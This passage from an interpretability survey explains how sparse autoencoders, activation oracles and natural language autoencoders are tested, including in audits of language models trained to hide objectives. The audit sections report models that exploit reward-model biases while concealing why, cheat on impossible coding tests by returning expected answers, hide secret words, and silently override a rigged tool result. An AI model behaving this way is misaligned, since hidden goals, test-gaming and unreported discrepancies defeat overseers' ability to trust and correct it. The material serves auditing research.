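For each physical concept, they ranked the latents by how well each one separated events with the concept from events without it, then tested the best ones on new events. One concept was a "clean" event, in which few pulses are flagged as more likely to be noise.

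Clean events in this sample also tend to be brighter, so a latent that tracks only brightness would separate them from noisy events, even on new data. To rule this out, the researchers matched clean and noisy events on five other variables: the number of pulses, the total charge (a measure of brightness), the number of unflagged pulses, and two angles that give the neutrino's true direction. After matching, a latent that tracks only brightness can't separate clean events from equally bright noisy ones, and its AUC falls to about 0.5.

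Most of the 1,024 latents matched none of the concepts tested. Among those that did, the matching test and a separate test of brightness removed many. Three latents in the last layer passed:

| Latent | Active on | AUC on new events | AUC after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Bright, clean events | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 1006 | Clean events | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 195 | Events made up mostly of flagged pulses | 0.84 | 0.85 |

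The researchers rejected latent 973 as a latent for brightness because it separates individual bright and dim events poorly, and the event on which it is most active isn't a bright one. Its average activity does rise steadily with brightness, so a graph of averages would suggest the label "bright events".

The controls also improved the label of latent 640. Among clean events, it still separated bright from dim ones with an AUC of 0.82, so the researchers called it a "bright-clean" latent instead of labeling it "clean events".

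A looser criterion would have given a much longer list. The researchers sorted events into ten groups by their share of flagged pulses and found 329 latents whose average activity rose or fell fairly steadily from group to group. Only two or three would be expected to show such a trend by chance, so most of the trends are real, and a Bonferroni correction would not have reduced the list to a few specific latents. Most of the 329 respond weakly to a broad mixture of noise and brightness.

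The method also found candidates nobody had planned to look for. Some latents were more active for neutrinos from one horizontal direction than from the opposite one. None passed the matching test, so the researchers report them as examples of the candidates an SAE can produce, not as discoveries.

The successful latents were only partly reproducible. The researchers trained the SAE four times. A latent like 640 appeared in every run and passed all the tests in three of them. Latent 195 had similar-looking counterparts in other runs, but only the original passed.

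These latents also had almost no effect on the model's estimate of direction. Removing latent 640 increased the error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents. However, when the researchers trained a new part of the model to predict how large the error would be, that part did depend on latent 640. Removing latent 973, which had failed as a label for brightness, increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees on clean events, so a latent can matter a lot to a model without matching a concept that physicists have named.

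### Whether a ranked list has found anything new

The researchers describe the neutrino result as a check that the method can recover known concepts. Physicists already know that some events are brighter or noisier than others, so the study did not discover new physics.

The same is true of most work on protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found up to 2,548 interpretable latents per layer and matched them to as many as 143 known biological concepts. A match with a known concept is good evidence for a latent's label, but it can't reveal an unknown concept. For discovery, the more interesting latents would be those that are coherent but match nothing in the databases.

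Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, give learning new biology as one reason to study protein language models. Gujral, a researcher on a similar project, says in MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* that this could happen "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful".

Larger resources now exist for this kind of search. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents have labelled all 16,384 latents in an SAE for the protein model ESMC. For example, they assigned 2,984 to places where other molecules bind and 1,189 to catalytic function. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, uses latents from ESMC to organise 6.8 billion proteins in an online atlas, so that biologists can form hypotheses about proteins nobody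 has studied.

But a language model describing a new pattern will probably use the closest familiar term. Some patterns may also be simpler than their labels suggest. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested ways of predicting which latents in another protein model are interpretable. A simple statistic, the share of a latent's active positions that contain its most common amino acid, predicted this at least as well as a more elaborate method. Many of the interpretable latents may therefore mainly detect one amino acid, like the latents in language models that fire on a single word.

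Results in social science are less dramatic but better tested. On the headlines, all 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs still predicted clicks after Movva and colleagues controlled for five hypotheses from an earlier study that used language models. On the speeches, 33 of the 100 hypotheses they generated were significant, and 28 of those still predicted the speaker's party after they controlled for 300 phrases from a well-known earlier analysis. The hypotheses can also be easier to interpret than phrases. The earlier analysis found that Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, while the hypothesis from HypotheSAEs was that they criticised oil companies. These results add detail to what researchers knew, but few political scientists would be surprised that Democrats criticised oil companies.

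The best candidate for a scientific discovery comes from medicine. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a study of Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente developed. Pleiades analyses DNA fragments circulating in the blood, and a classifier uses its output to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and ranked the latents by attribution. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

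This was unexpected, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. Probes had shown that Pleiades represented both length and methylation accurately, so the researchers could not tell from the probes which mattered more to the classifier.

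The researchers then tested the idea without the model. They calculated 2,478 measures of fragment length from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. A simple classifier based on these reached an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Similar classifiers for methylation and for the type of cell the DNA came from reached only 0.55 and 0.54.

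The evidence so far is too weak to support the claim on Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page that this is "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The test group had only 25 people, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. They overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better predictor.

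Goodfire also warns that fragment length could reflect a confounder instead of the disease. For example, if a clinic stored samples from patients and healthy volunteers differently, the DNA might break down differently too. The separate test group makes it less likely that a quirk of one clinic explains the result, but the biological explanation still needs experiments. The ranking produced a hypothesis that seems to be new to Alzheimer's research, and larger studies are under way to test it.

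## Whether latents help auditors find hidden behaviour

Nobody can yet say whether Goodfire's Alzheimer's hypothesis is correct, or what else the researchers overlooked in the same dictionary. Most discoveries are hard to score for the same reasons. Auditing a model with a planted behaviour avoids this problem. One group trains the model to do something odd and conceal it, and a second group tries to find out what it is. The second group's findings can be scored because the first group knows the answer.

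### Anthropic's auditing exercise

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that tried to please reward models. The training had three parts:

1. Invented documents taught the model that reward models share 52 biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
2. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases.
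3. It also learned never to admit why it behaved this way.

The model also exploited the other five biases. The only thing connecting the 52 behaviours is the model's belief that reward models rate them highly, so this is good evidence that it had learned the general aim of scoring well.

Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After the teams' open-ended work, Anthropic gave each one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other behaviours had the same cause. Three teams answered correctly.

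Some teams, including the most successful one, used SAEs. A single researcher on that team found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model texts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the latents. One latent's top-activating examples were training documents about the biases of reward models. Once a team had these documents, it could get the full list of biases by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about the subject.

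This is very close to ordinary browsing, except that the top examples came from the suspect model's own training data, so reading them led straight to the cause of the problem.

### What the latents added to a search of the training data

The latent may simply have matched the topic, because both the sentence and the documents about reward models are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Anthropic first thought that the latent had revealed information the model had learned but would not output. The researchers then used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, and it found the documents equally well.

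Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than any particular tool. Only one of the four teams lacked that access, and it was the only one that failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, since if one had failed at random, there was a one in four chance it would be that team. But the explanation is plausible, because finding the relevant training documents was the key step for the teams that succeeded.

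Latents did better than search in a different test, where the task was to explain why a model added chocolate to an omelette. A search with the recipe as the query found only other recipes. But the latents active while the model wrote the recipe included many for cooking and some for reward-model bias. The researchers switched these latents on and off and found that they were partly responsible for the chocolate.

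Searching the text can't reveal this connection, because the recipe doesn't mention reward models. But the researchers already knew the answer when they ran this test. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice a few odd latents in a list that was mostly about food.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeats the exercise with language-model agents in place of people. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to success.

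The SAE's training data also mattered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that those agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer agent and an SAE trained only on generic text, the SAE did not reliably help, whether or not the agent could search the training data. Agents found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

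A company auditing its own model could train an SAE on all of the model's training data. But if the incriminating documents are rare, the concept may still not get its own latent.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One model in each pair had stronger training against confessing than the other.

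The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The researchers told it that each model it investigated had a planted behaviour, and it could always chat with that model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool, which made 896 runs per tool.

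| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a second model writing varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| These three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

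SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. Interpretability tools in general helped only on the easiest kind, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five interpretability tools raised the success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

The SAE tool produced its output in four steps:

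1. It ran the model on 50 fixed prompts, which were mostly questions about the model itself, such as "What are you not allowed to say?"
2. For each token, it took the 50 most active latents at layer 50, with their existing labels. The SAE was one that Goodfire had released for the original Llama.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed latents whose labels were about punctuation, single words, code syntax or generic assistant behaviour.
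4. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how well the remaining latents for each token formed a specific theme, from 0 to 1. The tool dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.

The agent received only the latents that passed the filters, and could not run the SAE on text it chose. The filters may also have removed useful evidence. The instructions for the last step are to reject latents about an assistant's communication style, but some of the planted behaviours are stylistic, such as becoming more peppy as a conversation goes on. The list shows which latents are active, but a comparison with the original Llama would show which ones became more active after the behaviour was planted.

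The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw latents about AI governance and regulation, asked the model about AI policy, and discovered the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs.

If the SAE made no difference, the nine successes in 32 runs would be split this strongly in its favour only about 0.8% of the time. But the researchers chose this example from 56 models, so a gap this large is less surprising than it looks. They had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune the tool's filters. The way the agent got from the latents to the right questions is better evidence that the SAE helped. Even so, two of the tools that use a second model to write inputs each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

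### Why useful evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the agent and found that tools with informative output often failed to improve the agent's results. They give three reasons:

- **Agents did not use the tools enough.** In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, it never did so.
- **Noisy tools distracted them.** Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.
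- **Agents could not get from a clue to the right hypothesis.** It is easy to check whether evidence fits a known behaviour, but much harder to think of the behaviour in the first place.

The last problem clearly affected SAEs. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE tool showed a latent labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the right subject. The agent then asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding, but to see the cheating it needed to give the model an impossible problem with tests attached.

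Noise is a problem for SAEs too. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the lists contain many latents and that the agent has to decide which ones matter without knowing what it is looking for. Underuse is a less likely explanation here, because the SAE tool returned the same list each time.

### What the two tests show about browsing

Neither test is a good measure of how much browsing adds. In Anthropic's exercise, people chose their own inputs and read top examples, but a simple search would have found the same documents. *AuditBench* has far more runs, but its agent received a filtered list from generic prompts and could not follow up a clue by running new text through the SAE. A stronger agent, or a person, might have made better use of the same list.

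The set-up does not fully explain the SAE's weak results. Activation oracles, which describe activations in words, used the same 50 prompts and the same agent, and on the model that is sceptical of regulation the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with them, compared with 8 with the SAE. On the easiest kind of model, the agent did better with the oracles than with ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The labels of active latents therefore seem to be relatively poor evidence for an agent like this one.

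It is also unclear whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of what a model represents, which may make the change easier to spot. Anthropic's model was also unusual because a small set of documents explained everything that was wrong with it. On the other hand, the planted models were trained to conceal their behaviour, and the SAE in *AuditBench* came from a model that did not have the behaviour.

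### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a question with a placeholder token in front of it, and after the copy's second layer they add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$:

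$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers are all added at a suitable strength. The oracle learns to read them by answering questions about system prompts and yes-or-no questions about texts, and by predicting the words before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also outperformed the best SAE-based method at identifying a user's gender from models trained to conceal this knowledge.

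An oracle has an advantage in finding unexpected concepts because no dictionary limits its answers. The user must ask a question, but it can be as open as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" But the oracle nearly always gives an answer, even when it is likely to be wrong, because it was not trained to express doubt.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes two further problems. Some of an oracle's answers are too vague to be proved wrong. An oracle can also infer the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that, in which case the answer contains only what a reader could have guessed from the text.

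Better training data reduced vagueness and invented details in the oracles' answers, but invented details are still common. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it left an answer for only 19.4% of the items and discarded more than half of the correct answers.

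### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder rebuilds activations as an SAE does, but from a passage of text instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model together. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $x$ into a description, and the other, $R$, turns the description back into an activation. Training makes the reconstruction error small:

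$$\lVert x - R(V(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To encourage readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished systems account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions have led to at least one real discovery. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. They doubt they would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question.

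The descriptions also contain many false details. For example, a description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about a text's general theme are true more often than claims about its details. A claim that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is also more likely to be true than one that appears once.

These checks work only for claims about the text, so claims about what the model is thinking need indirect tests. For example, some descriptions suggest that Claude suspects it is being tested when it hasn't said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, which should reduce that suspicion. The rate of these descriptions fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some changes were small enough to be noise.

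The three tools therefore fail in different ways:

| Tool | What it gives the reader | Typical error | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Latents from a fixed dictionary | A wrong label, or no latent for the concept | Test the label on new text |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | A confident guess suggested by the question | Ask repeatedly, and reword the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description of one activation | Invented details | Compare with the text, and look for repeated themes |

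Simple arithmetic determines whether an SAE latent is active, so the reader only has to interpret what the activity means. The same latent is also active in many texts, so a reader can measure its specificity and sensitivity. With the other two tools, a reader can't easily separate what was in the activation from what the describing model added.

Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens.

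Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents using these autoencoders in an auditing exercise found the hidden objective of the Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data. With other tools, including SAEs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time.

This is a clear improvement, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. The SAE learned only from activations on generic text. Some of the successful descriptions may have drawn on information in the copy's weights, and not just on the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only needs a good lead, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what the suspect model's activations represented. When agents could search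 only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, search alone worked well and the descriptions gave no further benefit.

### Latents in audits of released models

In Anthropic's audits, researchers typically find a transcript with worrying behaviour first and then look for important latents that are active in it, according to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026). For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's published report on that model, they used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents, which also starts from something the researchers have chosen to study.

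The cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe from the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview fit this pattern, and none of them began with a latent. In one, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then checked this with latents and found some for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was still reading the problem.

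One reason not to start with latents is the amount of reading. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 500-token answer has 50,000 activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Anthropic has tried to reduce this by averaging the activations over a whole message and training an SAE on the averages, which would leave about 100 latents for the same answer.

In one test, a small model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE had one for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the averaged latents as the better description of a message 77% of the time. But the averaged latents were worse for picking out the right message from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often identify specific words.
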